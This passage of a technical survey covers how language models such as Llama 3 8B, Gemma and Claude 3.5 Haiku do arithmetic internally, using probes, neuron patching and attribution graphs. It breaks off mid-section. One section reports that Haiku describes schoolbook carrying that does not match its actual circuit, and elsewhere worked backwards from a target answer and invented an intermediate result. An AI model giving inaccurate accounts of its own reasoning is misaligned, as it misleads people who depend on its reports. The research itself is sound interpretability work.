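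Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) seem at first to contradict this in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave Pythia 12B prompts of the form "a + b + c = d. x + y + z =", a worked example followed by a new problem, and used the logit lens to look for the example's partial sums. Both a + b and b + c appeared, most clearly at the two equals signs and in the later layers. At their clearest, they were the top token in roughly a fifth to a quarter of prompts.

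The two findings are compatible because they concern different positions. Each equals sign comes after all the operands of its own sum, where the model predicts the result. The All-for-One subgraph allows any amount of calculation there, including A + B as an intermediate step, but it excludes a partial sum at B or C that the model needs for the answer. Polyakov and colleagues also studied a different model and did not intervene on the partial sums, so these may be readable without the model using them.

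Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, found a similar division in Qwen2.5-14B, using expressions such as 3 + (6 − 2). They copied the stream from one position into an expression made of zeros and checked which number the model then produced. The operands were readable at their own positions, and the intermediate and final results at the last token, from about layer 31 of 48. For some types of expression, the intermediate result faded as the final one became clearer. This suggests that the model may work in steps through successive layers at one position, rather than from token to token.

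In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) found the intermediate result as the top token in layers 16 to 27 of Llama 3.2 3B for 63.6 per cent of the expressions the model solved. They do not state the token position, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of steps.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) directly tested whether a model passes a partial result from token to token. Qwen2.5-7B had to solve two-step problems without writing out its working. Suppose the base prompt is "a = 1 + b, b = 4 + 1" and the source prompt is "a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1". Both give a = 6, but b is 5 in the first and 4 in the second. At the five positions between the equation for b and the token where the model predicts the answer, Merin replaced the base prompt's whole stream with the source prompt's after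 every layer. If those positions carry the value of b by itself, the model should compute 1 + 4 and answer 5, which is wrong for both prompts.

It did so in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of pairs. Replacing the stream at the operand that differed, the 4 in this example, produced the predicted answer in 88 to 90 per cent. The model therefore seems to go back to the operands instead of passing b along. A probe could still read b with up to 58 per cent accuracy at a position that the answer did not depend on. Merin also used pairs with different answers, where the same replacement produced the source's answer in about 8 per cent of cases, mostly because of the final "=". The model may therefore still carry a weak early trace of the answer, or of b together with the other number.

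It is still unclear whether Llama 3 8B computes A + B at the last token before reaching the answer. Khan and colleagues looked for sums of two operands in the output of the layer 20 MLP, which affects accuracy, and found almost no sign of them. The model might add all three numbers at once, or it might hold a partial sum in a form that the logit lens does not detect.

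## Changing one digit of the answer at a time

Llama 3 8B produces "578" as a single token, and most experiments on the model have treated the answer as one unit. A person adding on paper would work out the three digits one column at a time. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the model also handles the digits separately, with different groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds.

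### Digits inside a single token

The idea builds on *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024), which starts from models' errors in addition. When Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, most of its wrong answers are off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers have a single wrong digit, often not the units digit. A model that worked with a slightly noisy total would more often be off by 1 or 2.

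Levy and Geva then trained a circular probe for each digit. If t is the digit and h the residual stream at the number's last token, the probe is a matrix P chosen so that

P h ≈ (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The ten digits become ten points on a circle, and the angle of P h gives the predicted digit. On average across layers, these probes got every digit of a number right in 91 per cent of cases for Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent for Mistral 7B, which reads numbers one digit at a time. Probes for most other bases rarely passed 20 per cent accuracy. A probe that placed the whole number on one circle of 2,000 points was right less than 1 per cent of the time.

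The last comparison is harsh, because neighbouring points on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees for digits. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) combined many sine waves of different frequencies in one probe and recovered whole numbers in six models, with over 90 per cent accuracy in most of their tests, so the whole value is readable too. The two results are compatible if the model stores a number on several circles, as GPT-J seems to. For example, a circle of period 100 orders numbers by their last two digits, so it also gives a good estimate of the tens digit.

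Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, argue instead that models represent a number's value along a line. Their linear probes tracked the size of numbers closely but came within 1 per cent of the true value less than half the time. Their patching experiments on Mistral 7B fit a digit-by-digit account better. A probe could read the partial number 123 from the activation at the "3" in "1234". But when they replaced that activation with one from a 9, the model added as if the number were 1294, so the patch changed only that digit.

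Levy and Geva also tested their circles by intervening on prompts such as "375 + 0 =". At layer 3, they flipped the number's representation to the opposite side of one digit's circle. Flipping the tens digit should turn 7 into 2 and make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10 per cent of cases for the tens and 15 per cent for the units and hundreds, and about half of its answers were at least close. A similar edit along a linear direction worked in less than 1 per cent of cases. The circles therefore affect the answer, but Levy and Geva leave open whether the model also has other representations of the same number.

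### Choosing neurons for each column

These studies concern how models represent numbers, and a model could represent digits separately without adding them separately. To look for separate addition, Baeumel and colleagues recorded MLP activations at the last token on 1,000 sums without carries. They scored every neuron three times, once per column, using the Fisher score:

F = Σ n(c) × (μ(c) − μ)² / Σ n(c) × σ²(c)

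Both sums run over the digit pairs c that can occur in the column. For instance, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 both have the pair 7 and 1 in the units. Here n(c) is the number of prompts with that pair, μ(c) and σ²(c) are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on them, and μ is its mean over all prompts. The score is high if the activation varies a lot between digit pairs but little among prompts that share a pair.

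A neuron belonged to a column's group if its score passed a threshold. In Llama 3 8B, the thresholds for addition were 0.6 for the units, 0.5 for the tens and 0.9 for the hundreds. These thresholds are loose. The digit pair accounts for F / (1 + F) of a neuron's variance, which is only a third at a threshold of 0.5, and the rest can depend on the other columns.

"Neuron" also seems to have an unusual meaning here. *The Lookahead Limitation*, a follow-up by Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, gives the size of an MLP update in Gemma 2 9B as 3,584 and counts neurons out of that total. This is the width of the MLP's output, not of its hidden layer, so the neurons in both papers are probably output dimensions, like those that Stolfo and colleagues patched in GPT-J.

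The three groups together cover 60.3 per cent of the neurons in each relevant layer. Baeumel and colleagues found an overlap of less than 2 per cent between the groups at thresholds of 0.7 or more, and took this as a first sign of modularity. But the score limits how much overlap is possible, because a neuron can pass 0.7 for two columns only if those columns account for at least 82 per cent of its variance.

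### Eight possible answers

The causal test patches one group at "=" from layer 15 or 16, where the operand arrives, to layer 24. In the paper's example, the base prompt is "347 + 231 =" (578) and the source prompt is "261 + 512 =" (773). Patching the units group changes the answer to 573, with the hundreds and tens digits of the base answer and the units digit of the source answer.

This pair can't show whether the tens digit also changed, because both answers have a 7 there. In the 200 pairs that Baeumel and colleagues used for each measurement, the two answers differ in every digit. One such pair has the base prompt "123 + 456 =" (579) and the source prompt "123 + 562 =" (685). Each of the three digits can come from either sum, so there are eight possible answers. If the units group affects only the units digit, patching it should raise the probability of 575 and no other mixture.

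The table shows the average change in probability for Llama 3 8B, in percentage points, over pairs that differ in the second operand. The second column gives the answers for the example. The last row is calculated from the others, since the changes must add up to zero.

| Digits taken from the source | Example answer | Units group patched | Tens group patched | Hundreds group patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
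| none | 579 | −78.9 | −57.3 | −77.0 |
| units | 575 | **+30.9** | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| tens | 589 | +0.9 | **+22.8** | +0.5 |
| hundreds | 679 | +0.9 | +1.5 | **+45.6** |
| tens and units | 585 | +10.6 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| hundreds and units | 675 | +2.6 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| hundreds and tens | 689 | +0.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 |
| all three | 685 | +2.8 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| any other answer | | +29.8 | +26.1 | +24.8 |

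Tracking only 579 and 685 would have missed nearly all of this. For each group, the intended mixture gains the most of the eight, so the effect is specific as well as large. The units group is the least selective because it sometimes changes the tens digit too.

In the last row, 25 to 30 points go to answers outside the eight mixtures, which qualifies the result. Each of these answers has at least one digit that matches neither sum at that place. If that digit is in the patched column, as in 576, the patch changed the right column but transferred the wrong value. If it is in another column, the patch changed digits it should have left alone. The published figures don't separate these cases.

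Baeumel and colleagues also report flip rates, the share of pairs in which the model's top answer changes from the base answer to the intended mixture.

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
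| OLMo 2 7B | addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

The patch fails more often in the 70B model, mainly because the model still gives the original answer. For addition, the probability of that answer drops by only 29 to 41 percentage points. When Baeumel and colleagues patched the units group, however, the intended mixture gained 63 per cent of the lost probability in the 70B model, compared with 39 per cent in the 8B model. The larger model's groups may be as specific as the smaller model's but incomplete, or other components may still supply the original digit.

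### Two missing controls

Baeumel and colleagues scored the neurons on one set of prompts and measured flip rates on another, but they chose the threshold for each group using the test pairs. They tried seven values from 0.4 to 1.0 and reported the one with the best effect on the same 200 pairs. This may have inflated the flip rates, which could be checked by choosing thresholds on some pairs and measuring flip rates on new ones. The inflation is probably modest, because similar thresholds (0.6, 0.4 and 0.8) worked best when the first operand differed instead of the second, with flip rates of 42.5, 38.5 and 58.5 per cent.

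They also report no control with random groups of equal size. The three groups each hold on average at least a fifth of a layer's neurons, and patching any set that large over nine or ten layers could disturb the answer. A random control would show how much of the original answer's loss of 57 to 79 points comes from the size of the patch alone. The specificity result needs this control less, because each of the three groups mainly changes its own column and a random group would not be expected to favour one. Even so, 60 per cent of the layer is too large a share for "circuit" to mean a small, separate mechanism.

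Far fewer neurons can be enough to control a digit. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used patching to find 320 neurons in Llama 3 8B that matter for addition. Zeroing them cut accuracy from 92.0 to 0.3 per cent, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1 per cent. They then trained a linear classifier on 8,000 prompts to predict each digit of the result from the activations of the 320 neurons they had found, and ranked these neurons by their classifier weights.

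To turn an answer ending in 6 into one ending in 7, Du and colleagues zeroed the top 50 neurons for 6 and set the top 50 neurons for 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7. Across all pairs of digits, this method changed the units digit as intended in 81.4 per cent of prompts and the tens digit in 68.1 per cent. It worked for the hundreds digit in only 39.0 per cent, even with 100 neurons for each digit. Success rates ranged from 99.9 per cent for turning a final 8 into a 7 down to 21.9 per cent for turning a final 9 into a 4.

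Success means the answer has the target digit. Unlike the measure used for the eight mixtures, this one doesn't check whether the other two digits stayed the same. The random control covers only the zeroing of all 320 neurons, not the steering. The experiment does show that controlling a digit doesn't require thousands of neurons, but average activations chosen by an experimenter can change an answer in ways the model itself may not use.

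### When the patched digit should carry

All the results so far come from sums without carries. Baeumel and colleagues therefore patched the units group from "347 + 415 =", where 7 + 5 = 12, into "347 + 231 =", where the answer is 578. The new units digit is 2. If the group also transfers the carry, the tens digit should rise from 7 to 8, giving 582. If it transfers only the digit, the answer should be 572.

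Across 200 pairs, answers like 572 gained much more probability than answers like 582. The same happened one column further left, where patching the tens group from "347 + 482 =" mostly favoured 528, which omits the carry, over 628. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle carries.

Their selection method may have contributed to this result. A neuron that responds only when a column reaches 10 would have been inactive on all 1,000 selection prompts, so it could not have scored highly. The carry could also be stored in the group for the next column. The tens group might already hold the tens digit with the carry included, and patching the units group would not change it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a failed attempt to control carries through a learned subspace and notes the same limitation,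 that a null result doesn't show that carry information is absent from the network.

### Looking one digit ahead

In Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, only the hundreds and tens groups exist when the model predicts the first digit. Patching the hundreds group raises the probability of the source's digit by about 90 percentage points. Baeumel and colleagues call this test somewhat trivial because the hundreds group contains most of the neurons.

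The tens group is more interesting because the model is not yet writing the tens digit. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann patched this group in layers 28 to 31, again from "347 + 482 =" into "347 + 231 =". Over 200 pairs of prompts, the probability of the original first digit (here 5) fell by an average of 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of that digit plus one (here 6) rose by 48.8. The patch transferred the carry from 4 + 8 in the tens column. Copying the source's answer would have raised the probability of 8, its first digit.

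In Llama 3 8B, patching the tens group mostly moved the digit without the carry. The difference from Gemma makes sense if the group's role depends on what the model must output. Llama has to output the tens digit in the same pass, while in Gemma the tens matter at this step only for the carry. The Gemma result also shows that selecting neurons on carry-free sums can still find those that transmit carries.

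Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose that models look exactly one column ahead. Let t be the sum of the digits in the next column, and m the largest carry that could reach that column from its right. The model then picks at random between two estimates of the carry, each rounded down:

⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + m)/10⌋

With two operands, m is 1. For 147 + 293, the tens sum to 13 and both estimates are 1, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 147 + 255, the tens sum to 9 and the estimates are 0 and 1, so the model should answer 3 or 4 with equal probability, though only 4 is right.

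They tested this on 100 sums of each of five types. The table gives the share of correct first digits.

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no carry, tens below 9 | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| tens produce a carry | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| tens sum to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 94% | 68% |
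| tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 80% | 75% |

The errors occur where the rule predicts them, and where small trained models also fail. But on the last two types these models average between 71 and 87 per cent, while guessing would average 50, so they must be using some information about the units. Linear probes found only a little of it. Before the first digit, they predicted the units digit of the result with less than 24 per cent accuracy at every layer of Mistral and Gemma, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

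The one-digit lookahead rule is supposed to limit how often a model gets the first digit right. For two operands, the predicted limit is 97.4 per cent, assuming all 19 possible column sums are equally likely. But 9 is the most common sum, produced by 10 of the 100 digit pairs, so for random digits the limit should be about 95 per cent. Gemma 2 9B gets 98.8 per cent, above both limits. The rule describes well where these models fail, but it underestimates how accurate the largest of them can be.

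With more operands, carries can be larger and more column sums become ambiguous. The rule's predicted accuracy falls to 87.8 per cent for four operands and 54.0 per cent for eleven. The measured accuracy of Mistral and the Gemma models declines similarly, and falls below the prediction for the longest sums.

Llama 3 8B and the 70B model both handle a chain of carries better within a token than across two. The 8B model has no trouble with a 9 in the tens of a three-digit sum, because it produces all three digits together. In a six-digit sum, however, the first answer token covers only the upper three digits, so the model must predict the carry from the hundreds. Accuracy on the thousands digit drops sharply when that carry starts in the tens and passes through a 9 in the hundreds. In the 70B model, accuracy is 79 per cent without carries, 67 per cent when the hundreds produce the carry and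 48 per cent when the carry has to pass through.

### Heuristics as parts of digit groups

Digit groups and the bag of heuristics are two accounts of the same late layers of Llama 3 8B. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the accounts are compatible and that many heuristic neurons are parts of digit groups. For instance, a neuron that responds to even results depends only on the units digit, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 depends only on the hundreds digit.

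To explore this, they took the 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores for each column in each layer from 15 to 24, and plotted each neuron's average activation for every pair of digits. They give examples that match the idea:

- Neuron 136 in layer 19, in the units group, responds to even results.
- Neuron 2862 in layer 21, also in the units group, responds to results ending in 6.
- Neuron 232 in layer 17, in the tens group, responds when the first operand has a 0 in the tens.
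- Neuron 2705 in layer 23, in the hundreds group, responds to results from 900 to 999.

They call the analysis preliminary and don't count how many of the 600 neurons fit. Some agreement is also guaranteed, since a neuron can score highly for the units position only if its activation depends on the units digits. And if their neurons are output dimensions, they are not the hidden units that Nikankin and colleagues labelled, so the examples aren't direct evidence that those hidden units belong to digit groups.

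Some of the earlier heuristics depend on more than one digit of the result. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 depends on both the hundreds and the tens, and whether a result is divisible by 8 depends on all three digits. When Du and colleagues applied the original labelling method to their 320 neurons, using only single digits of the result as heuristics, just 66 received a label. Yet their classifier could read each digit of the result with over 90 per cent accuracy from all 320 activations combined. Information about a digit can therefore be spread over many neurons that don't individually meet the criterion for detecting it.

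## Claude 3.5 Haiku: an attribution graph for 36 + 59

When information about a digit is spread over many neurons, it may help to look for better units than neurons. The AI company Anthropic published two papers that take this approach in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. Both papers trace how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95.

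### Learned features in place of neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. Its units are called features, and only a few of them are active at once. The features at layer k read the residual stream x(k) there:

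a(k) = JumpReLU(W(k) x(k))

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. A feature can contribute to the MLP output at its own layer and at every later one, so the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer l is

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

where the matrices D hold what each feature writes. Training reduces the squared difference between these estimates and the real MLP outputs, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, of which 235 are active per token on average. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent.

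Replacing the MLPs with the features gives a replacement model. On its own, it is a rough copy of the original because errors build up from layer to layer. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, excluding the easiest ones.

For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run, and add back whatever the features missed at each layer and position. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match isn't evidence that both models reach the answer in the same way.

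### From features to a readable graph

An attribution graph has a node for every active feature at every token position, as well as for the input tokens and the likeliest output tokens. The corrections appear as error nodes. With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of a source feature s on a later feature t is linear:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation, and w(s→t) is the sum over all paths from s to t that pass through the residual stream and attention heads but no other feature. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the answer ends when it reaches one.

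Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that the weights into each node add up to one. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output. They keep the nodes that account for roughly 80 per cent of the influence, then remove weak edges. For a prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes. Finally, they group nodes with similar roles by hand, and the published diagrams show these groups.

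### The two paths to 95

Researchers usually label a feature by reading texts that activate it. For addition they could be more exact, by recording every feature's activity at "=" on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. This exposed mistakes they had made from text examples alone, such as labeling a feature that detects a 6 plus a 9 as one that detects sums ending in 5.

In the graph for 36 + 59, features at the operand tokens represent each number, its last digit and its approximate size. Attention brings this information to "=", where the work divides into two main paths:

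- The size path starts with features for adding something near 57. They feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92.
- The last-digit path starts with features for operands ending in 6 and in 9. They feed a feature for that combination, which feeds features for sums ending in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues also identify a path of medium precision that helps with the size estimate. Features for sums ending in 95 then combine the estimate with the last digit. If the estimate narrows the sum to 88–97, for example, 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5. The method needs no separate carry step, as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

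The features resemble the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, and almost none of the features represents the complete answer before the last layers. The graph also shows how the features connect, so Ameisen and colleagues describe a "graph of heuristics" rather than a bag of heuristics.

Lookup-table features respond to particular combinations of digits, such as 6 and 9. The model needs them as an intermediate step because a feature that reads the operands directly cannot detect a particular sum, such as 5. Such a feature adds one contribution from each operand, u(first) + v(second), and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same number as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active for both of the sums that equal 5, it must therefore also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which do not.

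### Inhibiting features in Haiku itself

The graph describes the replacement model, but the researchers tested it in Haiku itself. They reversed the sign of a group of features, changed the MLP outputs to match over a range of layers, and recomputed the later layers. They kept the attention patterns from the normal run.

| Features inhibited | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| operand ends in 6 | 98 |
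| operand ends in 9 | 91 |
| one operand ends in 6, the other in 9 | spread over a range of about 5 |
| sum ends in 95 | spread over a wider range |

Haiku would answer 98 if the 6 were a 9. By the same logic, inhibiting the 9 should give 92, but it gives 91, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits.

The effects on other features are better evidence for the two paths. Inhibiting either last-digit feature suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. Inhibiting the features for the operands' approximate sizes did the reverse.

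Some of this agreement is nearly automatic because, with attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next one depends on the same weights as the graph. The informative results are therefore the effects further along the path and on the answer. Effect sizes are also hard to interpret. The researchers reverse features because setting them to zero often changes the output too little, and they typically report the range of layers with the largest effect.

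The answers in the table also can't show that the tens digit is independent of a carry. Replacing the 6 with a 9 makes the sum 39 + 59, which is 98 by any correct method, and 9 + 9 carries just as 6 + 9 does. Digits whose sum doesn't carry would test this better. If features for a 1 plus a 2 replaced those for a 6 plus a 9, the two-path account would predict 93, the number near 92 that ends in 3, while adding by columns would give 83.

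### How Haiku explains its answer

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in a conversation and then asked how it got the answer. Its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph for "95" in this conversation contained the same addition features as the graph for the shorter prompt, so the question's wording had not changed Haiku's method.

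*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* attributes the mismatch between how the model adds and how it says it adds to differences in how it learned the two skills. The model learned to explain addition by imitating its training data, where people describe the schoolbook method. Its circuits for adding developed because they helped it predict the right numbers, and nothing in training requires its explanations to match those circuits.

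The graph is incomplete, so it cannot rule out that Haiku also computes a carry somewhere. But Haiku would probably describe the schoolbook method whichever circuit it used, so even an accurate description would be weak evidence of how it adds. Researchers can use a self-report to form a hypothesis about a circuit, but they need to test it with the same interventions they would use to test their own guesses.

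The steps a model writes before its answer can also mislead. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku worked backwards from a target answer and invented an intermediate result that would lead to it.

### Whether the graph holds for other prompts

Each attribution graph covers one prompt. To look for connections common to many sums, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each feature's output weights by each later feature's input weights. The resulting "virtual weights" don't depend on the prompt. Among features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, most connections made sense. For example, features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from the features for 6 plus 9 and for 7 plus 8.

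The general pattern at "=" therefore extends beyond 36 + 59. But these weights leave out attention, so they don't show that the operands always arrive by the same route. They are also harder to interpret outside arithmetic, because many strongly connected pairs of features are never active together.

The feature for a 6 plus a 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, it helps Haiku predict the year 1995, since the journal's first volume appeared in 1960 and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for a 9 plus a 9, Haiku predicted 1998. In the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", features for 4 plus 5 promote the answer 9 but also feed into features for 9 as an intermediate step towards 27.

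These are successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers have tried the method on open models. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports that the method recovers interesting structure in how GPT-2 compares numbers, and finds hints that the learned features may divide up a computation differently from the model. In August 2025 researchers from five organisations reviewed such replications, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. They call the graphs "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Transcoders can also break up a geometric structure, such as GPT-J's number circles, into separate lookup-table features.

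### Why heads attend where they do

The graph shows that information about 36 reaches "=", but not why any head attends to 36, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) partly addresses this gap. It uses a different kind of learned feature, from sparse autoencoders, to write each residual stream as a sum of features plus an error. A head's query–key score is then a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, and the largest terms show which features led the head to attend to a position. These terms do not fully explain the attention weights, which also depend on the scores at other positions.

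Kamath and colleagues studied how Haiku judges whether 18 + 5 = 23. Some attention heads attend more from "23" to the second operand when the statement is right, and others do so when it is wrong. At "23", a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacts with the feature for the second operand, which is 5 in the true version and 6 in the false one. This interaction has opposite effects on the two kinds of head. They found no clear sign that Haiku first computes 18 + 5 and then compares the result with 23, so checking a sum may use a different circuit from calculating one. They tested the heads by intervention on a question about the colour of a banana, but for the sum they report only attention patterns and feature interactions.

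Other researchers have simplified attention itself. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces ordinary heads with thousands of sparsely active ones that each write in a single direction. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine these heads with transcoders. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* instead retrains GPT-2 to use less attention. Across ten graphs, 90 per cent of the attribution came from 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. But those graphs describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

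### Error nodes and borrowed mechanisms

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through features. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from something other than errors, so paths that include some error nodes still count in part. On one prompt, the 18-layer model's graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, which means 39% of the influence passed through at least one error node.

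These scores have improved gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) distributes a fixed number of active features across layers as needed. With 360 features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 compared with giving each layer its own quota. Training the features to reproduce the model's output more closely doesn't necessarily help. In a GPT-2 experiment reported in the August 2025 review, this made the outputs more alike but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

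A graph with no error nodes could still be wrong, because two different procedures can produce the same outputs. Olah (2025) illustrates this problem for transcoders in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows one form of it in a small logical model with a known circuit, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step connections. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this. If A causes B and B causes C, for example, a graph may show A causing C directly. For 36 + 59, the number of steps in each path is therefore less certain than the separation between the paths, which the interventions tested in Haiku.

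Researchers can trace circuits through the model's own neurons instead of a trained substitute. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features were easier to interpret than neurons and gave more complete graphs. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and traced circuits through them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) goes further and describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise".

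## Llama-3.1-8B: moving a sum from one task to another, and when subspace patches mislead

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature for adding 6 and 9 also helps predict the year of a journal volume, so a model can use parts of its addition circuit on text that contains no written sum. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied such reuse systematically in Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8, as it would in a written sum, and then turning 14 into February. Their main evidence comes from moving the sum between the two tasks by subspace patching, which replaces only a few directions of the residual stream. But such patches can produce the expected answer by a route the model doesn't normally use.

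### Numbers as a line and four circles

Feucht and colleagues build on the account of GPT-J in which a number is a position on a line and a point on each of four circles. To find the circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the numbers up to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the residual stream after the first layer. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They added a period of 100 because that wave was also large and our number system has base 10. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the direction in which the activations varied most was close to a straight line. They therefore described the stream at the token for a number a as

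h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The bracket holds nine values. The matrix C, which they fitted by linear regression, assigns each value a direction in the residual stream. They call the whole shape a generalised helix because a point that circles while moving along a line traces a helix.

The Fourier transform alone is weak evidence for the helix. For instance, the wave with period 2 stood out when Kantamneni and Tegmark analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361. They therefore tested the helix by patching. The base prompt was a′ + b and the source prompt was a + b. In the base prompt, they replaced the activation at the first operand's token with the fitted helix for a, then measured how much the logit of the right answer to a + b rose. A fit that omits something the model needs should raise that logit less. The table gives the average rise at the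 best layer.

| What they inserted | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| the real activation | 8.34 |
| the helix | 7.21 |
| the four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| the nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| a polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix directions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. On three other tasks, including dividing by 5 and rounding down, the nine directions of greatest variation did better than the helix, so GPT-J probably stores more about a number than the helix captures.

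On a circle, addition is rotation. With a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 sits at 252 degrees and 5 at 180. Together they make 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds this way on all its circles, a method known as the Clock algorithm. It could use the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

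which requires multiplying a value from one operand by a value from the other. They could not find this multiplication in the model.

A model that represented numbers only along a straight line would need to place them very precisely to add them correctly. The best straight line through GPT-J's representations fits the numbers almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding along it gives the right answer for fewer than 20 per cent of the sums up to 100. GPT-J itself gets over 80 per cent of those sums right.

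In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix works well for the operands but less well for the sum at the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model's gated MLPs are responsible. Each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two values computed from the residual stream, so Llama may have ways of adding that GPT-J lacks.

### Searching for the month and the offset

Feucht and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour clock times, as well as plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the last token holds the month in the question, the offset (such as "six") and the answer. DAS learns a subspace of an activation that carries a chosen variable.

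The researcher first writes down an algorithm with named variables, which predicts what the model should answer if one variable took its value from another prompt. DAS then learns k perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix R, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The patch is

h = h(base) + R (Rᵀh(source) − Rᵀh(base))

where h(base) and h(source) are the residual streams in the two runs, and Rᵀh gives a stream's coordinates within the subspace. The patch gives the base run the source's coordinates and leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace unchanged. Training adjusts R until the patched model gives the predicted answers as often as possible.

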